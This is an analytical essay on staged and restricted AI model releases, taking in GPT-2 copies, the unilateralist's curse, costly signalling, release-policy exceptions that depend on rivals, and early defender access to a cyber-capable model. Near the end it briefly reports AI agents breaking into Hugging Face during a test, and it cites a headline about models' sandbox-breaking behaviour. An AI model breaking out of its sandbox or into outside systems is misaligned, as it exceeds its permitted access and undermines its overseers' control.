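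Their copy came out 75 days before OpenAI released the full model, and two days after OpenAI said it planned to do so within a few months. The copy probably brought access forward by less than 75 days, because Salesforce published a comparable model in September. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to release the full GPT-2 in November. The copies may therefore have brought OpenAI's release forward too, though OpenAI published no earlier schedule precise enough to check this.

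### Why a staged release depends on other people

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. About 4 to 7 months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. If OpenAI had published everything in February, there would have been no delay.

A staged release lasts only until somebody else publishes an equivalent model, so everyone able to build one has to agree to wait. Shevlane gives several reasons why such an agreement is hard to reach among AI researchers. They are spread across many organisations. One large conference in 2020 accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations, and purely academic teams wrote 54% of the papers. Universities can't easily stop their staff from publishing. Progress comes in small steps, so most of the methods needed to copy a model are already public. Researchers also build their careers on papers,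 and a model with a reputation for danger is a good subject for one.

The Grover team cooperated only partly. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, thought it was dangerous to keep models from researchers, who needed them to find defences. He still held back the larger versions, partly to avoid annoying colleagues who disagreed, but when researchers emailed him, he looked up their names on Google and sent them the models. The team also published the training code, which the Brown students then used. In September it released its largest model, about two months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

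Companies followed the schedule more reliably. The Israeli company AI21 thought the risk of fake news was exaggerated, but it published only a small version of its model out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and released the code without the weights. An OpenAI employee attributed this to fear of bad publicity. Shevlane points out that companies review papers before publication, can overrule their researchers, and employ lawyers and policy staff who worry about such things.

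Some of this restraint might have happened without OpenAI's example. NVIDIA sells chips, so it gains when people train large models and has less need to give them finished ones. In early 2020, months after the full GPT-2 became public, Google withheld the weights of a chatbot and Microsoft withheld the weights of a 17-billion-parameter language model. A lasting change in norms could explain this, but so could ordinary commercial caution. Shevlane could not interview the researchers involved.

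### Objections from 2019

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction among language researchers. They claimed that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it to attract media attention. OpenAI had added to this suspicion by letting journalists try the full model before other scientists could.

Shevlane explains that a laboratory can hardly avoid the charge of seeking attention when it withholds a model, because it has to justify the decision by saying that the model can do something new and dangerous. Other researchers hear this as a claim to a breakthrough, and academics already thought that company laboratories got too much credit. OpenAI may have been both worried about the model and pleased with the attention, but its motive makes little difference to how others responded. The attention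 mattered because it drew in people like Leahy. Withholding the model with less publicity might have delayed copies for longer, but it would not have started the public debate OpenAI wanted.

EFF, a digital-rights organisation, objected that OpenAI was endangering the custom of open publication, and wanted it to give academics the full model. Private companies already have commercial reasons to keep their work secret, and scientific custom is one of the few things that push them to share. If a respected laboratory withholds a model for safety reasons, others have an acceptable excuse to do the same.

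EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. Fake news has no manufacturer who can issue a fix, and in February OpenAI had given no date for a full release. OpenAI partly answered this complaint by publishing the full model within nine months. Its partnerships did little to meet the demand for access, since in August it named only four research groups that were studying the larger versions.

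The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued against an open letter calling for the model's release, and disputed the common belief that access to AI is good in itself.

EFF's prediction is hard to test. Leading companies did become more secretive, but their models also became far more valuable, which would have encouraged secrecy anyway. The objection does show that a precedent can have effects its author didn't intend. OpenAI wanted to make caution respectable, but a competitor could conclude from its example that secrecy was acceptable.

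### The unilateralist's curse

More than five groups had the means to publish a copy of GPT-2, and only one of them had to do so for a copy to become public. In a 2016 paper that Shevlane cites, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can take an action alone, the member who has the most favourable view of the action decides for everyone. The group will then act too often, even if every member is careful and well-meaning.

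Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each laboratory able to publish it has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If five laboratories judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty, it is 88%. The chance rises with the number of laboratories even though each is no more likely to make the mistake.

The paper proposes that each member give weight to what the others think. If the five laboratories agreed to publish only when at least three of them favoured it, the chance of a mistaken release would fall below 1%, but a majority could also block a good release. If publication required everyone's consent, the most pessimistic laboratory would decide, and the problem would become too few releases rather than too many.

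GPT-2 fits the first part of this description well. The groups that had copied it disagreed about how dangerous it was. Most of them waited, and those who saw the least danger ended the delay. In his first post, Leahy came close to the recommended remedy by announcing his plan and inviting objections before acting.

The case fits poorly in other ways. The curse concerns people who want the same thing and disagree about the facts. The Brown students and OpenAI agreed fairly well about how easy the model was to copy, but disagreed about whether early access would help attackers or defenders more. Google's chip business had its own interest. The decisions were also not independent. When the Grover team published its largest model in September, one reason it gave was that other large models were already public. The first release made later ones easier to justify, which the simple calculation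 ignores.

The curse also applies only if the release is a mistake, and this one may not have been. According to Shevlane, OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019), was cautiously optimistic because the feared surge in machine-written disinformation had not yet appeared. If publishing was harmless, the optimists were right and the others gained nothing by waiting, except for any effect the delay had on the norm.

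### What people later made of the precedent

In a post in early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its caution over GPT-2 in 2019 had been out of proportion to the model's power, and blamed an assumption that very capable AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later headed OpenAI's policy research, called this rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 step by step and shared what it learned, just as it later claimed to do with all its models. He worried that the new account would make people demand overwhelming evidence of danger before accepting a delay.

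Shlegeris had hoped that the episode would make caution easier for later developers. Six years later, OpenAI, which had started the episode, was using it as an example of too much caution. A precedent depends on how people later describe what happened, which neither OpenAI in 2019 nor Leahy could control.

In June 2024, after moving to Anthropic, Clark reassessed the decision in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He looked back on "wild-eyed technologists" who had made very confident claims about safety and policy. In a passage quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he maintained that well-founded predictions of harm tend to come true, but that the people who make them have a poor record of predicting when the harm will arrive, how widespread it will be and how severe. He considered this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy.

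By then, Willison noted, anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20, compared with the $50,000 the Brown students had estimated less than five years earlier. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 2,500, so a delay that depended on copying being expensive could not last long.

Clark's criticism applies to both the forecast of direct harm and the argument from precedent. If developers withhold a model because of a danger that does not appear when predicted, others may conclude that such warnings are exaggerated and discount the next one. People would then expect developers to be more willing to release, the opposite of what Shlegeris wanted. This risk is greatest when a laboratory justifies a delay by predicting imminent harm, and smaller when it says openly, as Shlegeris did to Leahy, that the present model is probably harmless and the delay is practice.

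Clark still supported one recommendation from the original announcement, that governments should systematically track what AI systems can do and how they spread. Such tracking could have helped OpenAI in February 2019, when it had to guess how many months it would take someone else to publish an equivalent model.

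## Promises to hold back, and the conditions attached to them

A developer that wants its rivals not to rush their releases can promise not to rush either. In the game with two developers, such a promise could lead both to test their models, but only if each believes the other. A developer also gains the most from breaking its promise when the model is most valuable.

Suppose A promises to test its models and would lose 3 in trust by breaking that promise. Its expected loss from releasing untested, c, is 1. If B tests, A earns 8 by testing and 9 by releasing untested. Breaking the promise would gain A 1 and lose it 3, so A keeps it. Then A builds a model so far ahead that releasing it while B tests would be worth 20 before subtracting c, instead of 10. A would now gain 11 by breaking the promise and still lose only 3, so it would break the promise for the model its rivals most worry about.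 A long record of kept promises wouldn't reassure them much, since A built that record when it had little to gain by breaking them.

### Four ways to make a promise expensive

A costly signal is a statement or act that others can believe because the sender loses something by sending it or would lose something by backing down. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds, which differ in when the loss occurs and whether the sender's later conduct changes its size.

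| Kind | When the developer pays | An example about releases |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | It promises in public to have every model tested before release, so skipping the tests would damage its reputation |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | It builds an expensive testing facility before it has a model to test |
| Installment costs | Over time, whatever it does later | It agrees to pay inspectors every year to verify how it runs its models |
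| Reducible costs | At once, but good conduct later earns some of it back | It deposits money with a third party, which returns the money if the developer tests before releasing |

The deposit adapts an idea for governments from *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). CSET's own example of a reducible cost is investment in models whose workings people can interpret, which is expensive at first but can pay off later.

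In the game, a penalty for breaking a promise adds to c, the developer's expected loss. A developer with c = 1 releases regardless of what its rival does. A penalty of 3 raises the total to 4, so the developer will test if it is confident enough that its rival will too. A penalty above 4 makes it test even if its rival does not. A refundable deposit of the same size has the same effect. Sunk and installment costs lower the developer's earnings equally whether it tests or releases, so they do not change which choice is better. They can help only by revealing what kind of developer is paying them.

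Real signals often mix these kinds. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring takes roughly 20% extra computing, which is an installment cost as long as OpenAI keeps it up. But the company could stop, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

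### When a signal tells careful and careless actors apart

Patell and Guest use signalling games to study whether a country on course to dominate others through AI could convince them that it would not do so. The danger in these games is that a frightened rival starts a war to prevent the domination.

State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, and State B then decides whether to attack. If B waits, A gains overwhelming power and decides whether to use it. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a war, and dominating B would be worth 50 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one.

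Sunk costs fail completely as a signal here. A restrained A would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the war and also gain the 50. An aggressive state will pay any amount that a restrained one would, so B learns nothing from the payment. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

Tying hands can work even though it doesn't reveal A's character. If dominating B would bring a penalty of at least 50, both kinds of A make the promise and keep it, so B doesn't need to know which kind it faces. A deposit of 50 that A forfeits by attacking has the same effect.

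The signal separates the two kinds only if an aggressive A prefers an early war to making the promise, so that only a restrained A makes it. Patell and Guest show that this can happen with tied hands or a refundable deposit if the aggressive state greatly fears leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because B would then catch up. With these numbers, leaving the advantage unused must reduce the aggressive state's payoff by at least 10, and the penalty must be at least 60.

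Two difficulties remain even with a well-designed penalty. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that AI could make a state so rich and strong that a penalty that looks enormous today would seem trivial later. The second, the type shift problem, is that governments change, and so do the aims of the people in them. If B would lose 100 by being dominated and 10 by going to war, it should wait only while it thinks the chance that A turns aggressive and attacks is at most 10%.

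Companies deciding when to release a model are in a different position, because a careful developer can gain more from being believed than a careless one can. For example, a careful A with c = 6 always tests, and a careless A with c = 1 always releases. B will test only if it thinks A will. The careful A earns 8 if B tests and 3 if B releases, so being believed is worth 5 to it. The careless A earns 9 if B tests and 7 if B releases, so deceiving B is worth only 2. If A spends 3 on a testing facility it does not otherwise need, B can conclude that A is careful, because a careless A would spend more than it gained.

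So sunk costs do not necessarily fail as signals for AI companies, as they do in the games about states. They would fail if the prize were larger. If releasing alone were worth 20 to A, deceiving B would be worth 12 to a careless A, while being believed would still be worth only 5 to an A careful enough to test, so B could not tell them apart by how much they spent. The type shift problem applies more directly, since a company's chief executive, owners or need for money can change between making a promise and having to keep it.

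### Anthropic's delay of Claude in 2022

A developer can also signal through its actions. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) counts public statements and press releases as signals, along with anything else observable that informs people's beliefs about a company or its product. The best-known example of restraint by a leading AI company is a signal sent through action.

Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but did not offer it to the public. In early 2023, it said it had chosen to use Claude for safety research first, and had begun deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. Three years later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic had worried that a release would start an arms race, and that holding back was "very commercially expensive".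 He was speaking in a podcast interview described in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

CSET argued in a report that by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic credibly signaled its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to provoke. CSET classed the lost business as an installment cost, which Anthropic could not recover later. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and the report's comparison of the two companies reportedly contributed to her conflict with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

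The delay is evidence that Anthropic was willing to give something up, but it is less clear how much. Hardly anyone foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be, so when Anthropic decided to wait, it may have expected to lose much less business than it did. A company might also hold back an early product to get more time to improve it.

The signal also came too late to calm the companies rushing to respond to ChatGPT, because most people learned about the delay only after ChatGPT was out. It could still give Anthropic a reputation for caution that might influence later expectations. But Anthropic had already lost the business whatever it did next, so the loss itself gave it no further reason to hold back a future release.

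Some people doubt that the delay slowed anyone down. In an online discussion, one commenter suggested that OpenAI had built ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude. This is conjecture, which the commenter thought only about 30% likely and supported with no document or witness.

Another participant replied that even if this was true, Anthropic had not caused the public excitement that followed, because OpenAI launched a product and Anthropic did not. The participant ranked a developer's options from least to most likely to speed up the field: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, showing it off in public, and releasing it. On this ranking, Anthropic avoided the two worst options but may have slipped from secrecy to the middle one, where competitors already learn that such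 a model can be built.

### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

Many people took the delay as a sign that Anthropic had a general policy of building models as capable as anyone's for its research, but not being the first to release them. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the state of the art. People who had believed there was such a policy accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, and others said it had never made one.

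The strongest testimony comes from people who had talked to Amodei. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly came away believing that the company had explicitly committed not to advance the frontier. His public comment was later taken down, and others have described it from memory. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in large models but offer outsiders only "second-best" ones, and would wait for somebody else to move before catching up. He thought its first two public models fitted that plan, since Claude 2 was still substantially weaker than GPT-4.

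Some Anthropic employees disagreed, according to a person who raised the matter with them at a social event. The employees said, roughly, that Anthropic might have been trying to do this a couple of years earlier but had never explicitly committed to it. A long-standing member of the same community said they had heard of the supposed promise only once before Claude 3, and only third-hand.

Anthropic's published statements fall between the two positions. In 2023 it wrote that it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", and that safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technologies. It also said it had waited to deploy Claude until the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. A reader could reasonably expect Anthropic to keep holding back, but these statements describe an aim and a past decision, and they do not rule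 out releasing the best model in the world.

The documents show that Anthropic held Claude back and said it wanted to avoid speeding up the field. The claim that it made a promise rests on people's memories of private conversations. Critics have variously suggested that listeners read too much into a vague remark, that Anthropic honestly changed its mind, or that it deliberately deceived people. The public evidence cannot settle which explanation is right.

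The episode shows why private assurances make poor signals. Tying hands works only if an audience can recognise a broken promise and punish it, and here the audience disagreed about whether Anthropic had made a promise. If only 40% of the people whose trust Anthropic valued thought it had broken one, the penalty would be 1.2, compared with 3 for breaking a published commitment. Meanwhile, Anthropic may have gained from the assurance, because investors and recruits who cared about safety and believed it had another reason to choose the company.

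A published promise would also have needed to define the frontier. Branwen pointed out that Claude 2 could take in longer texts than any other decent model, even though it was weaker than GPT-4 overall, so whether it advanced the frontier depends on which ability is measured. By the time of Claude 3, GPT-4 had been public for a year and rivals had newer models in development. Claude 3 could have been more capable than any other released model without being more capable than those.

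### OpenAI's written exception

A company can put its promise in writing and specify when the promise will stop applying. A rival-dependent clause in a safety policy lets a developer relax its safeguards or skip a pause because of what a competitor has done. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, contained one.

The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each of these three areas, OpenAI defined a "High" and a "Critical" level of ability. It promised not to deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level the promise also covered development, and the exception applies to both levels.

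| | What OpenAI committed to | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | It must "rigorously confirm" that another leading developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | What counts as confirmation, and which safeguards are comparable |
| Limit on risk | Relaxing its own safeguards must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm | How large an increase is meaningful |
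| Limit on safeguards | Its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's | By how much |
| Who decides | A group of OpenAI leaders advises on safeguards, senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions | Whether anyone outside the company has to agree |
| What it publishes | An acknowledgement that it is making the change, and information to support its claim to be more protective | How much detail, since OpenAI may redact its safety disclosures |

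OpenAI's blog post announcing the policy described the trigger more narrowly than the framework does, mentioning only a rival that "releases" such a system, whereas under the framework developing one is enough. A credible leak about a competitor's internal model could therefore start the process, although OpenAI would find it even harder to confirm what safeguards an unreleased model had.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the exception when the policy appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gave a mostly favourable assessment of the policy's structure, but argued more broadly that the policy was not much of a commitment because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. If that is right, the exception matters less than it seems, because a company has little need for a formal way to relax a requirement that was already loose.

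When OpenAI's advisory group judges whether a new model's safeguards are good enough, it must consider, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without any formal change to the requirements. OpenAI said it would publish the reasoning behind major deployments, but in this case it would not have the specific duty to announce a change that it has under the exception.

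OpenAI fixed the baseline for one category, biological and chemical weapons. It defined the High level by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so competitors' later releases do not change the baseline. This avoids part of the "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model seems harmless next to the last one. A model will still count as dangerous when many other models can do the same, but OpenAI may then require weaker safeguards for it.

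Legal requirements may limit how far OpenAI can use the exception. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with a Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It sets a lower bar for serious harm, which includes a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further measures. The part on accepting risk makes no allowance for a competitor's lower standards, though OpenAI draws on "insights from other deployed models" when it assesses risk. OpenAI (2026) said the older policy is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

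A company can also change the policy itself. In 2025 OpenAI promised that if a model reached the Critical level, it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also said it expected to update the policy before a model reached that level. In August 2026 it concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra and announced that it was rewriting the policy, which it considered out of date, according to Constantin. The promise seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI stopped work. But OpenAI began the rewrite only when keeping the promise meant halting a model's development, which is when outsiders would most want the terms to stay fixed.

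In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews at each stage from training to public release, and said the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own safety standards. That decision is some evidence that a company won't always find a reason to release, even if its promise to hold back has an exception that depends on what rivals do.

### The case for a conditional promise

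An unconditional promise can reward the least careful company. If A is bound to test and B releases, A earns 3 and B gets most of the customers, who then use a model with weaker safeguards than A's. Suppose A's normal safeguards prevent 95% of serious accidents, B's prevent 50%, and A could release at once with safeguards that prevent 70%. Every customer who would otherwise have used B's model would be safer using the version A could release at once. This argument applies to accidents among ordinary customers, but not to people who would have waited to use AI if A hadn't released.

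A conditional promise can also be easier to believe. Developers in the middle range of the game want to test when their rivals test and release when their rivals release, so rivals have good reason to doubt such a developer's promise to test whatever happens. But a developer that promises to test unless somebody else releases is promising what it would want to do anyway, and its rivals still learn something useful about its intentions.

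The condition may even discourage the first release, because it warns a company that its competitors would follow quickly.

### How one release could loosen three policies

Problems arise when several developers have such clauses. For example, developers A, B and C might each receive 1,000 dangerous requests a month, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and have safeguards that stop 95% of them. Each may relax its safeguards if a direct competitor has weaker ones, but must keep them stricter than that competitor's. C competes with B, and B competes with A, but A ignores C.

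C then releases a model whose safeguards stop only 50%. B invokes its clause and lowers its own to 60%. A would never have reacted to C, but it reacts to B and lowers its safeguards to 70%.

| | Requests that get through at C | At B | At A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| After C's release | 500 | 50 | 50 | 600 |
| After B responds | 500 | 400 | 50 | 950 |
| After A responds | 500 | 400 | 300 | 1,200 |

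C's release lets through 450 more dangerous requests a month, and the other two companies' responses let through another 600. The rule that each company must stay stricter than its competitor prevents them from repeatedly undercutting one another, and in this example the effect of C's release weakens from one company to the next. If the clauses allowed each company to match its competitor, the total would be 1,500.

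OpenAI's condition about overall risk should block these steps if the people making dangerous requests stay with the same company, because B's response then raises the total by more than half. But if they all switch to whichever model has the weakest safeguards, all 3,000 requests go to C and 1,500 succeed, whatever A and B do. B and A could then each honestly find that relaxing their safeguards adds nothing to the risk.

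That finding would no longer hold if C repaired its model and went back to stopping 95% of misuse requests. The misusers would then move to B, where 1,200 of their 3,000 requests would succeed. If A and B had kept their original safeguards, only 150 would succeed. OpenAI's exception doesn't explicitly require it to restore the safeguards once the competitor improves, and a company used to faster releases and fewer refusals might be reluctant to do so.

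Clauses like these also make a single mistake more serious. Suppose each of the three developers has a 10% chance in a given year of releasing a poorly protected model, independently of the others. Without the clauses, the expected number of such releases is 0.3. With them, if the other two always follow, there is a 27% chance that all three end up with weak safeguards, and the expected number rises to 0.81. If each of the others follows only half the time, the expected number is about 0.56.

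The fear of being followed could offset this by making the first release less likely, but only if the fear is strong. If the others always follow, each company's own chance of a careless release would have to fall from 10% to about 3.5% just to bring the expected number of releases back to 0.3. Fear won't deter a company that releases a dangerous model by mistake, because the company doesn't know it is provoking the others.

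Three companies would need very similar policies for this to happen, but companies do borrow from each other's policies. OpenAI acknowledged in its framework that its reports on models' abilities and safeguards paralleled a practice of Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy had influenced OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track. Companies could borrow exceptions in the same way. They could keep most of the benefit of a conditional promise with less of the danger if they set a minimum level of safeguards that no competitor's conduct could lower, and agreed to restore the rest by a fixed date after the competitor fixed its model. They would also need to judge the combined effect of all their responses, since B and A can each add an amount of risk that seems tolerable on its own.

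## Restricted releases and whether restraint spreads

Rivals also react when a developer holds a model back without having promised anything. They may take the delay as a sign that caution is normal, or they may learn what to build next and which customers nobody is serving. A restricted release encourages both reactions because a few organisations get the model while everyone else only hears how good it is.

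### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, but did not make it generally available. The model was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. According to the announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

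*Project Glasswing* describes the programme of the same name through which Anthropic gave access. It names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for the programme, after which participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

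Google, one of Anthropic's closest rivals, was also a launch partner, so it had access to Mythos Preview even though the public did not. Participants could use the model through Google's cloud service.

Anthropic gave a reason that concerned other developers. It wrote that at the current rate of progress, "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people who would not use them safely. EleutherAI had made a similar prediction when it argued for publishing a large language model, but Anthropic concluded that defenders should be able to use whatever months remained before that happened.

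### Copying the restriction, or hurrying to match it

A week later OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work. OpenAI restricted it too, but let in more users than Anthropic had.

OpenAI may have restricted its model because a norm had spread. Anthropic had shown that a company could announce its best model, sell it only to vetted defenders and be praised for it, and OpenAI followed that example. Or Anthropic's announcement may have served as an advertisement. Security teams learned that such models existed and that most of them could not have Anthropic's, so OpenAI hurried to offer them an alternative.

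OpenAI cannot have built the model in a week, and it had probably planned some kind of vetting before 7 April. In that week it could still have changed the release date, the publicity and the number of users. It may have given wider access because it wanted the customers Anthropic had turned away, or because it judged its own model less dangerous. Only its plans from before 7 April could settle this.

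Both readings can be true, since a company can copy the form of a release and also bring its date forward. The accounting rule for second-order effects then has to include the change in how much harm the rival's release does, as well as the change in its probability. Suppose that Anthropic's announcement raised the chance of OpenAI releasing a security model that month from 50% to 80%, and that a public release does 4 units of harm and a restricted one does 1. If OpenAI would otherwise have released publicly, Anthropic's example changes the expected harm by 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.2 units, a reduction even though OpenAI moved sooner. If OpenAI would have restricted its model anyway, the change is 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3 units, an increase.

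Competition alone could make a rival copy the restriction. In the two-developer game with c = 3, both developers earn 8 if both test. Suppose A opens its model to vetted partners while it tests, and this takes 2 away from B. B now earns 6 if it keeps testing privately and 7 if it releases untested. Its best choice is to start its own restricted programme, if that wins its customers back and returns it to 8. But a rival that has no way to vet customers, or no model fit to show them, does better to release untested, earning 7 rather than 6.

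### From fifty partners to general sale

Anthropic widened access in steps. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, which had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the later steps. The successor, Mythos 5, went to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic withdrew it under the June export controls and later restored it to some US organisations with the government's approval. Mythos 5.1 also went only to a small vetted group, but security teams and biologists can now apply for the newest version through two verification programmes.

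Anthropic made the Claude Fable models to sell abilities at the level of Mythos Preview more widely, with safeguards that block or limit dangerous work. Fable 5 was available by 12 June, when the export controls interrupted access, so ordinary customers waited at most 66 days.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes the two as the same underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The public can therefore use the new model for most purposes but not for hacking. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it maintains that the safeguards are just as robust.

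### How long a head start should last

Early access helps defenders only if it lasts long enough for them to fix flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. A defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) builds a game around this difference.

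The game's three players are an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and chooses a window of W weeks in which only the defender has the new model. A window of zero is a public release. The developer can also choose an embargo, under which neither side gets the model.

The defender and the attacker then race to patch or exploit one or more flaws. Each attempts one step a week, and the chance of success depends on which AI model it has. An attacker with a working exploit does 1 unit of damage a week, which falls as the patch spreads over about nine weeks. The attacker can also study a patch after it ships to work out what it fixes.

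The developer maximises

**U = u − 0.05 × W**

where u is the defender's welfare (a negative number, because it is mostly damage) and 0.05 is what each week of delay costs the developer.

Averages for a single flaw show where the benefit comes from. If a step succeeds with probability k each week, it takes 1/k weeks on average. Adding up the steps, and leaving out the attacker's option of studying the patch, gives these times:

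| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after | First, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use the older Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving Mythos Preview to both attackers and defenders speeds up both, but it helps attackers more because the model improved most at writing exploits and attackers have fewer steps to complete. Giving it only to defenders shifts the advantage to them.

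Landolt and colleagues find that the best early-access window for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 24 weeks when attacker and defender compete over two flaws, and about 12 weeks when there is only one. Compared with a public release, the 24-week window raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. The delay subtracts 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 from the developer's payoff, leaving a net gain of 2.28. When the researchers varied the success rates at random within their estimated uncertainty, some period of early access was the best choice in 95% of draws.

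The direction of this result is more believable than the number of days, and Landolt and colleagues caution that their method identifies a strategy rather than a precise duration. They had no data on what delay costs a developer, so they tried a range of costs and picked one at which the choice of window was not trivial. A developer that loses more by waiting gets a shorter window. Five simulated experts, all run on the language model GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates from test results. The developer in the game also cares about damage to others as much as about its own costs, which a real company may not.

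The most important assumption is that the attacker stays on the old model until the developer chooses to end the window, which means no rival releases a similar model in the meantime. The researchers leave competition between developers to future work.

How much protection a restricted release gives defenders depends heavily on whether rivals show restraint too. As a rough illustration, suppose that at the end of each week there is a 5% chance that some rival makes an equally dangerous model public. The chance that no rival does so during a 24-week window is then 29%, and defenders can expect about 14 protected weeks. If announcing the restricted model spurs rivals on and doubles the weekly chance to 10%, the expected protection falls to about 9 weeks. If the announcement instead leads rivals to restrict their own models and the weekly chance drops to 2%, the expected protection rises to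 about 19 weeks.

A 24-week window for Mythos Preview would have ended on 22 September. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity on its own scale, although the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cyber abilities, which would put an open equivalent in October or November. On these dates, most of the window would have passed before a comparable model was released, though a determined attacker might have got round a rival's filters or obtained a leaked account before the window ended.

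### Statements and changed release dates in late 2026

Talk of restraint increased greatly from July onwards. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins by its own models. Industry employees wrote a letter urging restraint. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers embed outside evaluators, coordinate on the pace of progress and seek agreement between countries. Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

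Some of what followed was speech and some of it changed what customers could buy.

| 2026 | Statement or pledge | Effect on releases |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September, Anthropic | Calls for a slower pace; pledges embedded evaluators | None directly |
| 12 September, OpenAI | Altman pledges to match the evaluators | None directly |
| 15 September, Meta | Zuckerberg implies that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary | Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security |
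| 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI | Pauses training of its most capable models | No release date publicly tied to the pause |
| 28 September, OpenAI | Explains that GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet its standards | Cancels the October release |
| 30 September, Google | Presents Gemini 4 Argon as going to defenders first | Paying customers get it 13 days later |

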